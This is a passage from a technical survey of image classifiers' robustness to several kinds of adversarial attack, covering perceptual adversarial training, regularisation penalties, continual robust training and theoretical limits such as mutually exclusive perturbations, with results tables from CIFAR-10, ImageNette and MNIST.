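| Elastic | 94.06% | 79.47% | 29.33% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Kaleidoscope | 96.03% | 91.97% | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gabor | 94.08% | 92.39% | 16.58% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

The other four networks had average accuracies between 19% and 27% and a union accuracy of zero. So all 12 beat the constant classifier on average accuracy but lose to it on both worst-case measures. Training on noise gives the best average accuracy. Training on Kaleidoscope gives almost complete resistance to Kaleidoscope but none to noise or StAdv.

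StAdv reduced the accuracy of the two noise-trained networks the most. Elastic attacks were much milder here than at the highest strengths in MultiRobustBench, and left the ℓ2-trained network with 45.13% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one with 51.00%.

Results this close to chance can differ between networks. Another ℓ∞-trained network in the same study had a union accuracy of 11.9% over the four usual attacks, slightly better than guessing. It kept 14.87% accuracy under StAdv, compared with 6.34% for the network in the table.

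### Training on whatever people overlook

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to train models without choosing an attack type. Their method, *perceptual adversarial training* (PAT), is adversarial training under an LPIPS limit, which covers noise, spatial and colour changes together.

Searching under an LPIPS limit is hard, so they turned the limit into a cost:

$$\max_{x'}\; M(x', y) - \lambda \max\left(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\right)$$

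M is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class y, and d is the LPIPS distance. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows steadily beyond it. The full attack, LPA, adjusts λ for each picture and moves the final result back inside the limit. Training uses a faster version that skips both steps, which makes PAT nearly as fast as ordinary adversarial training.

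One LPIPS limit can cover several attack types because their adversarial examples lie at similar LPIPS distances from the original pictures. Their ℓ2 distances differ widely, so an ℓ2 limit large enough to include them all would allow so much noise that the network would learn poorly.

The next table compares PAT with other methods on CIFAR-10. The four attacks are ℓ∞ noise at 8/255, ℓ2 noise at 1 (twice the usual strength), StAdv and ReColor. LPA has a limit of 0.5.

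| Training | Clean | StAdv | Union of four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise | 86.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 noise | 85.0% | 7.8% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Worst of all four attacks | 84.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.1% | 28.4% | 21.2% | 9.1% |
| PAT | 71.6% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| PAT with variation regularisation | 72.5% | 61.8% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

PAT had higher union accuracy than training on the four attacks themselves and took about a quarter of the time, but its clean accuracy was much lower.

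These four attacks may not have been entirely unforeseen. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that the LPIPS limit permits many of the changes the other attacks are allowed to make. Laidlaw and colleagues found supporting evidence on ImageNet-100, where LPA also broke nearly every picture that ℓ2 noise or StAdv could break.

LPA reduced the PAT network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9.8%, just below the 10% expected from random guessing. The network was trained with an LPIPS limit of 1, twice the limit in the test, so its training covered changes of this type and size. LPA may have succeeded because it finds changes that the quicker attack used in training can miss.

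On ImageNet-100, a PAT network had a union accuracy of 32.5% over five attacks (the same four types plus JPEG), compared with 12.3% for a network trained on ℓ2 noise and 0.5% for one trained on ℓ∞ noise. LPA reduced the PAT network's accuracy to 2.4%, close to the chance level of 1%.

Manifold regularisation, which Jin and Rinard proposed in 2020, trains a network with random noise instead of attacks. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, it matched the union accuracy of training on all four attacks. A network can therefore gain some resistance to attacks it was not trained on just by responding less to small changes in its input.

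### Why steadier outputs might help

Variation regularisation, from 2022, rests on the same idea and comes with a theoretical argument. Let h(x) be the network's outputs for picture x, and let N(x) contain every altered version of x that an attacker may use. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal define the network's *variation* as

$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\max_{x_1,\,x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2$$

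Suppose the defender trains on a set of changes S, and the attacker uses a larger set T that contains S. The average loss under T can then exceed the loss under S by at most a constant times V(h, T). V(h, T) is the greatest distance between the outputs of h for two copies of the same picture altered by changes in T, averaged over pictures.

The defender can't measure V(h, T), the variation under the unknown attack, without knowing T. The argument therefore depends on an *expansion function* s, which rises from zero and satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every network under consideration. If such a function exists, reducing V(h, S), the variation under the training attack, also lowers the upper bound on V(h, T).

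An expansion function does not always exist. If S contains only the unaltered picture, V(h, S) is zero for every network, whatever V(h, T) is. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proved that an expansion function exists for noise attacks on linear models, as long as the model doesn't amplify some directions of change vastly more than others. They also measured the variation of 315 saved versions of 15 small networks under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise. In every case, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded one variation by the other. This is encouraging, but they didn't measure this for StAdv, where the method helps most. They also warn that the bounds can be loose and may predict the loss under a new attack poorly.

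The method adds the variation on the training attack to the loss. On a large ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.28% to 25.33%. Union accuracy rose from 1.10% to 14.72% in a test that included ℓ∞ noise at 12/255 and ℓ2 noise at 1. Accuracy under the training attack hardly changed, but clean accuracy fell from 85.93% to 72.73%. On a smaller ℓ2-trained network, union accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 0.33% to 11.77%, while clean accuracy fell only from 88.49% to 85.21%.

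Adding the penalty to PAT mainly helped against LPA, where accuracy rose from 9.8% to 30.8% with no loss of clean accuracy.

The two PAT networks and the manifold-regularised one are very probably the same networks that later led MultiRobustBench's worst-case ranking, since their clean accuracies match those in the benchmark to within rounding. All three score well above chance on the union of four attacks, but below chance on the benchmark's worst attack.

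### A bound on the gap between two attacks

The 2022 argument applies only when the attacker's set of changes contains the defender's. It doesn't cover StAdv and ℓ2 noise, because each includes changes that the other excludes. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues proved a similar result for any two attacks.

Let h(x) now be the network's *logits*, the class scores it computes before turning them into probabilities. Attack 1 may use the changes in C₁ and attack 2 those in C₂. Let L₁ and L₂ be the average losses under the two attacks, with L₁ the larger. For n random pictures, the following holds with high probability:

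$$L_1(h) - L_2(h) \le \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\max_{x' \in C_1(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i) \rVert_2 + \max_{x' \in C_2(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i) \rVert_2\right) + D$$

M limits how fast the loss can change as the logits change. D accounts for random variation in the sample and shrinks as n grows.

In the proof, each attack moves a picture's logits from their original position to a new one. The two losses differ by at most M times the distance between the new positions. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of the distances from each new position to the original. Replacing each of those two distances with the largest that the attack could produce gives the bound. With a small change to the proof, the same bound also applies to the gap between the union loss over both attacks and the loss on unaltered pictures.

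The bound suggests adding the distance moved to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = L + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i) \rVert_2$$

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues call this *adversarial ℓ2 regularisation*. The "ℓ2" refers to the distance between logits, so the method works with any attack. Variation regularisation is closely related, but it measures the distance between two altered copies instead of between an altered copy and the original. Its penalty is always between one and two times as large as the adversarial ℓ2 penalty.

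To save time, they search for the largest movement with a single step. They also tried replacing the search with uniform or Gaussian random noise.

The bound gives a reason to try the penalty but doesn't guarantee that it will work. A defender who knows only attack 1 can reduce the first distance in the sum, but the second may not fall with it. A small gap also doesn't mean high accuracy. The constant classifier's logits never change, so its gap is zero, yet it is right only 10% of the time. The ordinary training loss has to keep the network from becoming similarly insensitive to its input.

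Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues found experimental support for the link between movement and loss. They continued training ℓ2-trained networks on both ℓ2 noise and StAdv, and tracked the total movement under the two attacks. The gap between union loss and clean loss rose and fell with the total movement, and both the gap and the movement were much smaller with a penalty than without.

### Above chance on one measure, below it on the other

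These are the results of the 12-attack test for networks trained on one type of noise, with and without a penalty:

| Trained on | Penalty | Clean | Average | Worst attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 noise | None | 91.08% | 44.25% | 0.79% | 0.10% |
| ℓ2 noise | Variation | 89.99% | 48.94% | 13.41% | 5.40% |
| ℓ2 noise | Adversarial ℓ2 | 89.57% | 48.92% | 17.44% | 5.94% |
| ℓ2 noise | Uniform noise | 88.34% | 49.16% | 22.57% | 6.23% |
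| ℓ2 noise | Gaussian noise | 86.89% | 49.33% | 16.54% | 4.18% |
| ℓ∞ noise | None | 85.53% | 48.66% | 6.34% | 1.31% |
| ℓ∞ noise | Variation | 82.58% | 50.50% | 18.98% | 5.08% |
| ℓ∞ noise | Adversarial ℓ2 | 83.18% | 50.02% | 19.50% | 5.52% |
| ℓ∞ noise | Uniform noise | 78.04% | 51.63% | 26.57% | 8.36% |
| ℓ∞ noise | Gaussian noise | 80.65% | 52.06% | 26.04% | 6.28% |

All eight penalised networks score above 10% on their worst attack and below 10% on the union. The two measures differ so much because the attacks cause errors on different pictures. The worst attack on the best network is Pixel, which leaves 26.57% of pictures correctly labelled, but more than two thirds of those (18.2% of all pictures) fail under at least one of the other 11 attacks. The equivalent figure for the network that Jiang and Singh trained on three types of noise is only 1.7% of all pictures.

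Random noise gave higher union accuracy than the searched penalties in three of four cases and takes less compute, but it reduced accuracy on the attack used in training. With uniform noise, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy under ℓ∞ noise fell from 50.98% to 40.59%, while the searched penalties kept it slightly above 51%.

Such penalties can probably do better than 8.36%. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues report that larger random noise raises average and union accuracy further, but again lowers clean accuracy. They tested the searched penalty at λ = 0.5, but an ℓ2-trained network with λ = 1 kept 48.23% accuracy against StAdv, compared with 17.44% for the one in the table.

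A better attack could also lower these numbers. The penalty flattens the network's outputs around each picture, which could cause gradient masking. Gradient masking can't fully explain the gain against noise, because the four-attack test used the full AutoAttack package, which includes a search without gradients. The penalty still raised the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy under ℓ∞ noise from 28.41% to 34.00% in that test. The much larger gain against StAdv was measured only with a 20-round gradient search.

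### Attacks that arrive one at a time

The penalty was designed for defenders who learn about new attacks after deploying a model. In this setting, called *continual adaptive robustness*, the defender knows a set of attacks K(t) at time t, and the set grows. The defence is judged by its union loss over K(t).

For a grace period Δt after a new attack appears, the defender must keep this loss no higher than δ_unknown. After that, the loss must be no higher than a stricter limit, δ_known. The defender therefore needs a model that already has some resistance to the new attack, and a way to update it quickly without losing resistance to the old ones. Retraining from scratch on every known attack would require a long grace period, and keeping one unchanged model would require looser limits.

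Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues train a network on one attack for 100 epochs, then fine-tune it for ten epochs whenever a new attack appears. They call this *continual robust training*. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they start with ℓ2 noise, then introduce StAdv, ℓ∞ noise and ReColor in that order.

The simplest way to update the network is to fine-tune it on the new attack only. This makes the network forget earlier ones:

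| Latest attack in training | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union | Union with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 noise | 69.7% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% | 31.27% |
| StAdv | 45.45% | 54.5% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 5.87% | 21.14% |
| ℓ∞ noise | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% | 7.74% | 36.62% |
| ReColor | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.6% | 69.03% | 2.49% | 19.2% |

Fine-tuning on ℓ∞ noise cut accuracy under StAdv from 54.5% to 11.17% without the penalty, but only from 61.5% to 47.33% with it. After training on all four attacks, the unpenalised network had a union accuracy (the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every attack) of 2.49%, far below chance. Training on an attack at some point therefore does not ensure that a network will still resist it later. The network's resistance to ℓ2 noise returned when it trained on ℓ∞ noise, presumably because the two types are similar.

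The remedy is *replay*, which means continuing to use the old attacks during fine-tuning. One version uses Tramèr and Boneh's max method, which trains on the worst attack for each picture. Another uses less compute by drawing one attack for each batch, favouring attacks with high recent losses. Croce and Hein had used this rule for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise in E-AT, and Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues extended it to any set of attacks.

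The next table compares the final networks on all four attacks. The times for sequential training include the initial training and every update.

| Training | Clean | Average | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 noise only | 91.17% | 36.28% | 1.24% | 8.7 |
| ℓ2 noise only, with penalty | 89.43% | 54.38% | 31.27% | 17.2 |
| Sequential, one attack per batch | 86.64% | 54.41% | 29.44% | 15.7 |
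| Sequential, one attack per batch, with penalty | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.9 |
| Sequential, worst attack per picture | 83.64% | 57.71% | 36.02% | 26.8 |
| From scratch, random attack per batch | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.2 |
| From scratch, average over attacks | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% | 51.6 |
| From scratch, worst attack per picture | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.1 |

The second row is the most surprising, because a network trained with the penalty on ℓ2 noise alone did about as well as two of the three networks trained from scratch on all four attacks. Three rounds of fine-tuning then added less than four points to its union accuracy.

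Sequential training with the penalty reached 34.92%, close to the 37.44% of the best network trained from scratch, and took less than half the time. The penalty explains only part of this result, because sequential training without it, on the worst attack for each picture, reached 36.02% in about the same total time, though with lower clean accuracy.

The penalty helps more with the delays and gaps in protection along the way. Before any new attack appears, it raises union accuracy over the four attacks from 1.24% to 31.27%, so the defender has some protection during the first grace period. Later updates are also shorter. The update for ReColor took 3.4 hours with the penalty and one attack per batch, and 8.5 hours with the worst attack per picture. The quicker way of training from scratch takes 13.2 hours, but the defender would have to repeat it for each new attack.

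Fine-tuning a network on some attacks can weaken it against others that the defender doesn't know about yet. With the penalty and one attack per batch, fine-tuning on ℓ2 noise and StAdv cut accuracy under ℓ∞ noise from 34.00% to 15.36%. Union accuracy over all four attacks halved to 15.29%, then recovered once training included ℓ∞ noise.

The order of the attacks also affects the result. When the sequence began with ℓ∞ noise instead of ℓ2, sequential training on the worst attack for each picture reached 41.48% without a penalty, higher than any network trained from scratch. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues leave open how a defender should choose the first attack.

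Another experiment tested the penalty during fine-tuning alone, using 144 combinations of a first and a second attack. The searched penalty usually raised union accuracy over the two attacks, with the largest gain, 8.66 points, when StAdv came first and Kaleidoscope second. Random noise, which had worked well in initial training, lowered union accuracy for many of the combinations.

### Results on other pictures

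The 144 combinations used ImageNette, a set of ten classes from ImageNet. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also ran the four-attack sequence there and on CIFAR-100. These are the union accuracies when the sequence starts with ℓ2 noise and the updates use one attack per batch:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| ℓ2 noise only | 1.24% | 3.16% | 2.34% |
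| ℓ2 noise only, with penalty | 31.27% | 18.01% | 4.37% |
| Sequential | 29.44% | 36.31% | 10.57% |
| Sequential, with penalty | 34.92% | 42.62% | 8.11% |
| From scratch, worst attack per picture | 37.44% | 55.31% | 18.74% |

On ImageNette the penalty again raises an ℓ2-trained network from below chance to above it and improves the final network. But training from scratch leads by much more than it does on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the penalty helps the initial network a little and makes the final one worse. All the CIFAR-100 networks beat the 1% chance level, even the one trained on ℓ2 noise alone.

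Without the penalty or any updates, an ImageNette network trained only on ℓ∞ noise still had a union accuracy of 50.32% over the four attacks, about five points less than the network trained from scratch on all of them. It kept 61.32% accuracy under StAdv at 0.05, the attack that had pushed noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks below chance. The two experiments differ in both image size and network size, so we can't tell which explains the gap. But they do show that the same attack can do much less damage to noise-trained models on one dataset than on another.

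## Can any classifier resist several kinds of attack at once?

On real images, networks trained on a few attack types at moderate strength can resist them all at once, beating guessing by a wide margin. But Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in an artificial task with two classes, two attacks can conflict so completely that any classifier that resists one must fail against the other, and no classifier can average better than a coin flip over the two. Results on CIFAR-10 rule out such a complete conflict at the strengths tested. Real images do have another limit, since a strong enough attack changes what the picture shows.

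### A task where two attacks conflict

Tramèr and Boneh took their task from earlier work on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers called features:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

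The strong feature x₀ usually equals the label. The other d features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean slightly above or below zero, depending on the label.

With p₀ = 0.95, α = 2 and d = 10,000, η is 0.02. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. The strong feature alone matches the label 95% of the time, and the best combination of the strong and weak features predicts it about 99% of the time.

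Two attackers can now alter these features. The ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.04 here. That hardly affects the strong feature, but it can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, making the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The ℓ1 attacker may make changes whose sizes add up to 2. That hardly affects the sum of the weak features, which is about 200, but it is just enough to change the strong feature from +1 to −1.

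| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% | 2.3% |
| Constant classifier | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each of the two rules that use the input resists one attack almost perfectly, but neither beats the constant classifier's average or union accuracy. Theorem 1 of Tramèr and Boneh shows that no classifier can, for any p₀ and α.

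To see why, suppose the ℓ∞ attacker takes an input labelled +1 and shifts its weak features, so that its strong feature is typical of +1 but its weak features are typical of −1. The ℓ1 attacker can produce the same combination by taking an input labelled −1 and flipping its strong feature. These two kinds of attacked input have the same distribution but opposite labels, so a classifier that does well on one must do badly on the other.

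Let p be the probability that a classifier answers +1 on such inputs. Let q be the probability that it answers +1 on the mirror image, where the strong feature is typical of −1 and the weak ones of +1. Its accuracies under the two attacks are then

$$\text{acc}_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p + (1-q)\big), \qquad \text{acc}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big((1-p) + q\big), \qquad \text{acc}_\infty + \text{acc}_1 = 1$$

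The average is therefore exactly 50% against these two attacks. Other attacks within the same limits may lower it further, so average robust accuracy is at most 50%. Worst-attack and union accuracy can't be higher than the average. The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, so a larger network or more training data wouldn't help.

The answer depends on the attack strengths. If the ℓ∞ limit in the example falls from 0.04 to 0.01, the sum of the weak features still has a mean of 100 after the attack. The weak-feature rule keeps 84% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise and 97.6% under ℓ1 noise, and its union accuracy is 84%. The two attack types conflict completely only when each is strong enough to reverse the evidence that the other does not change.

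Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs *mutually exclusive perturbations*. Their general definition requires every model to have an average error of at least 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of classes, and they describe this as no model doing better than trivially. That description is correct for two classes, where the constant classifier's error is 1/2. With ten classes, the constant classifier's error is 90%, but the definition requires an error of only at least 10%, so two attacks would count as mutually exclusive even if some model averaged 90% accuracy against them. The threshold that matches guessing is 1 − 1/|C|. Both theorems concern two classes, so the difference doesn't affect them.

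### Noise and small shifts

Spatial attacks did the most damage to the models on MultiRobustBench, and Theorem 2 covers a simple version of them. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and let the strong feature vary a little around +1 or −1. The weak features all have the same distribution, so moving them has no effect. A small rotation or shift matters only because it moves the strong feature to one of N positions. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 7 × 7 = 49.

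A classifier can ignore all N positions and add up the remaining weak features. It then resists shifts but fails under ℓ∞ noise. If it relies on the strong feature instead, it resists noise, but the attacker can hide that feature among the weak ones. The theorem gives a bound for every classifier:

$$\text{average robust accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

The excess over guessing shrinks towards zero as the attacker gains more positions to choose from.

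The proof relies on a spatial attack that imitates flipping the strong feature. The attacker first swaps that feature with one of the N positions at random. A single unusual value is hard to find among N noisy ones, so inputs whose strong feature pointed to +1 become almost indistinguishable from inputs where it pointed to −1. The attacker then chooses a second swap as if the input had started with a strong feature of the opposite sign. The result closely matches a flipped strong feature, and the rest of the proof follows the argument from Theorem 1.

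The bound doesn't give a number for any particular N, so Tramèr and Boneh estimated one by simulation, with α = 2, at least 200 weak features and N = 49. One classifier has less than 10% error under ℓ∞ noise, and a different one has less than 10% error under shifts. Any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks, so its average accuracy is at most about 57.5%, which is slightly better than guessing but far below what the two classifiers achieve separately.

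### Attacks that combine types

In these theorems, the attacker can use only one attack type per input. An attacker who mixes types, using a fraction β of one type's allowance and 1 − β of the other's, may do more damage.

An attacker gains nothing by mixing two types of ℓp noise against a linear classifier. The parts of the mix change the classifier's score by amounts that add up, and their sum is at most a weighted average of the changes that the two full-strength attacks could cause, so it can't exceed the larger of them.

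This is true even though the mixed attacker can reach many pictures that neither attack reaches alone. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) derives formulas for how far the attacks reach separately and when mixed. With CIFAR-10's usual limits for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise, the shortest change outside both sets has an ℓ2 length of about 0.22. Mixing the two attacks covers every change up to an ℓ2 length of about 0.61, which is why E-AT can leave out ℓ2 noise at the usual strength.

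Non-linear classifiers can be vulnerable to mixing. In one version of the artificial task, Tramèr and Boneh raise the ℓ1 limit to 3 and lower the ℓ∞ limit to 1.5η. A non-linear rule has a union accuracy of at least 65% on this version. It uses the strong feature's sign but not its size, so pushing that feature far past zero does no extra damage. But an attacker who mixes the two attacks can use a third of the ℓ1 limit to set the strong feature to zero, and two thirds of the ℓ∞ limit to move the mean of every weak feature to zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can score above 50%.

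Mixing noise with spatial changes is stronger than using either alone, even against linear classifiers. Sometimes moving the strong feature to an adjacent position does the most damage. That move uses only a small part of the spatial allowance, which leaves most of the noise allowance for the other features.

Tramèr and Boneh tested mixed attacks on the networks they had trained on the more damaging of two attacks for each image. To combine noise with rotations, they tried random rotations and shifts within the reduced limits, added noise to each, and kept the most damaging result.

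| Dataset | Attack types | Union accuracy | Accuracy under mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise and rotations | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ noise and rotations | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Mixing two types of noise lowers accuracy by only three points, as one would expect if the network is nearly linear close to each image. Mixing noise with rotations lowers accuracy more, especially on MNIST, but all three networks stay far above the 10% expected from random guessing.

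Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* that a real attacker has little reason to scale either attack down, because faint noise is just as hard to see on a rotated picture as on an upright one. In a similar artificial task, they proved that no linear classifier can beat 50% when the attacker uses both at full strength, although one can exceed 99% on unaltered inputs. Their proof assumes the attacker can move the strong feature to an eighth of all positions, and it leaves open whether deeper networks could do better.

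They also tested CIFAR-10 networks trained with TRADES. For each image, the attack searched a grid of rotations and shifts for the most damaging one, then added ℓ∞ noise.

| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ noise | Rotations | Union | Both at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Rotations | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Worse of the two for each image | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
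| Both at once | 82.8% | 39.8% | 68.0% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| Random choice of noise, rotations or both | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

Training on the worse of the two attacks gives almost 50% union accuracy but only 14.3% accuracy when the attacker uses both at once. A version of that network with less weight on robustness has 46.5% union accuracy, well above chance, but below-chance accuracy of 7.0% when the attacker combines the two.

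Training on a random choice of noise, rotations or their combination worked much better, keeping accuracy at 35.3%. Oddly, this also beat training on the combination alone. The true accuracies may be somewhat lower, because the attack adds noise to the rotation that does the most damage by itself, which may not be the best one to add noise to.

### Do real images have the same conflict?

The theorems show that a complete conflict is possible, but give little indication of how common it is. Tramèr and Boneh warn that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data and "need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice". They guess that current models pick up superficial statistics of the training images that behave somewhat like the features in the artificial task.

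Two attack types are mutually exclusive only if every possible model fails against at least one of them, so one model that resists both shows that they aren't. The networks in the table of mixed attacks do this on CIFAR-10 at the strengths tested. Their errors under the two attacks also overlap more than those of the weak-feature rule in the artificial task, which averages 49.9% over the two attacks but has a union accuracy of only 2.3%. The CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise averages 64.1% and has a union accuracy of 61.1%. If it classifies an image correctly under one attack, it usually does so under the other, which suggests that some images are easier to classify robustly.

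A classifier could also escape the conflict by recognising which type of attack had altered its input and using the right specialist. In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved that different attack types leave distinguishable traces in a toy task they designed. Their two-stage system identifies the type of attack, then passes the image to a specialist. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it beat earlier adversarially trained models by more than 5% on the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. They argue that an attacker has to compromise between fooling the first stage and fooling the specialist.

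No classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks in the setting of Theorem 1. An input with a positive strong feature and negative weak ones could be a +1 after an ℓ∞ attack or a −1 after an ℓ1 attack, and the classifier can't tell which from the input. With photographs, however, a person can usually still see what the picture shows after either attack. If no allowed change alters the correct label of any image, a classifier that always gave the correct label would resist every allowed attack, however many types there were. The attacks alone don't rule out such a classifier, though it may be very hard to learn.

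### Computing the best possible accuracy

For a fixed collection of images, the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could reach is a definite number. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, worked out how to compute it. They look for conflicts, meaning groups of images from different classes that an attacker could turn into one identical picture. A classifier has to treat that picture the same way whichever image it came from, so its probabilities of being right on the images in the group can add up to at most 1. The best accuracy on n equally weighted images is the solution of a linear program:

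$$\max_{q \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \;\text{ for every conflicting group } e$$

Here q_v is the probability of classifying image v correctly under attack.

Suppose there are three images, each from a different class. If the attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, the classifier can choose at random between the two possible labels, which gives 50% accuracy. If the attacker can make all three identical, no classifier does better than one that always gives the same label, which has 33.3% accuracy.

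Dai, Ding and colleagues applied this to the CIFAR-10 training set under ℓ2 noise and found that the lowest possible error was zero at limits of 1.0 and 2.0, two and four times the usual strength. The best models with certified robustness had errors of 60% at 1.0 and 80% at 2.0. On a smaller problem with only planes, birds and ships, an adversarially trained network's error didn't fall much below 60% at a strength where the lowest possible error was still close to zero. Random guessing would give an error of 66.7%.

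They computed limits for ℓ2 noise only, but the result at 2.0 also covers some unions of attack types. Every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so all the changes allowed by the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits fit inside an ℓ2 limit of 2.0. The lowest possible error against both types together is therefore also zero. This reasoning doesn't extend to spatial attacks, to ℓ1 noise at 12, whose ℓ2 length can reach about 3.5, or to the strongest ℓ∞ noise in the benchmark, whose ℓ2 length can reach about 5.5.

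Zero error means only that attackers can't make training images from different classes coincide. A classifier that memorised every training image and its surroundings would therefore resist all the attacks on those images, but it might be useless on new ones. The calculation shows that collisions between training images don't explain the errors of current models. Those errors could come from the networks, the training method or the difficulty of learning from a limited number of images.

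### When an attack changes the right answer

Robust accuracy normally counts an answer as correct if it matches the label of the original image. That is a mistake if the attack has changed what the image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. A model that still answers "3" is counted as correct, although a person would now read a 5.

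They call such pictures *invariance adversarial examples*, because the model's answer stays the same when it should change. With ordinary adversarial examples, the answer changes when it should stay the same. A simple distance can't separate the two cases perfectly, since some tiny changes alter the meaning of a picture and some much larger ones don't. If the limit ε is small, harmless changes that exceed it may still fool a model trained within it. If ε is large, the model learns to ignore some changes that matter. A distance that always agreed with human judgement would avoid this problem, but finding one is as hard as solving the classification task, because it would let us classify any picture correctly by comparing it with labelled examples.

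To measure the effect on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that finds a similar-looking digit from another class, aligns it with the original using small rotations and shifts, and alters the original to resemble it as closely as the limit allows. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

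| ℓ∞ limit | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One tested model had a certified accuracy of 87% at the limit of 0.4. On the program's 100 pictures at that limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, its answers matched the human labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same even on digits where it should have changed.

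A classifier that always agreed with people would score badly under the usual method. On the hand-altered digits, its answers would match the original labels at most 12% of the time, so it would appear to do little better than guessing. Scoring against a union of attacks makes this problem more likely, because one label-changing attack is enough for an image to be counted as an error.

Adversarial training seems to make models too insensitive to changes in the input, even at moderate limits. On digits altered within the 0.3 limit in ways that changed their label, an undefended network matched people's labels 33% of the time, and a network trained on ℓ∞ noise at 0.3 never did. Also training on small rotations and shifts improved agreement, but networks trained this way at large limits still matched people's labels less often than the undefended one.

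Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task on which models resisted large changes, but they also give examples from photographs. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 change of size 19 can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible. For CIFAR-10, they cite a 2018 study in which ℓ∞ noise of 25/255 reliably fooled the people labelling the pictures.

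That is almost exactly the top ℓ∞ strength in MultiRobustBench, so the benchmark's strongest noise may change the right answer for more pictures than we would expect from its size. But noise can't explain most of the benchmark's worst scores, which generally come from spatial attacks.

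## What does the result say about adversarial training?

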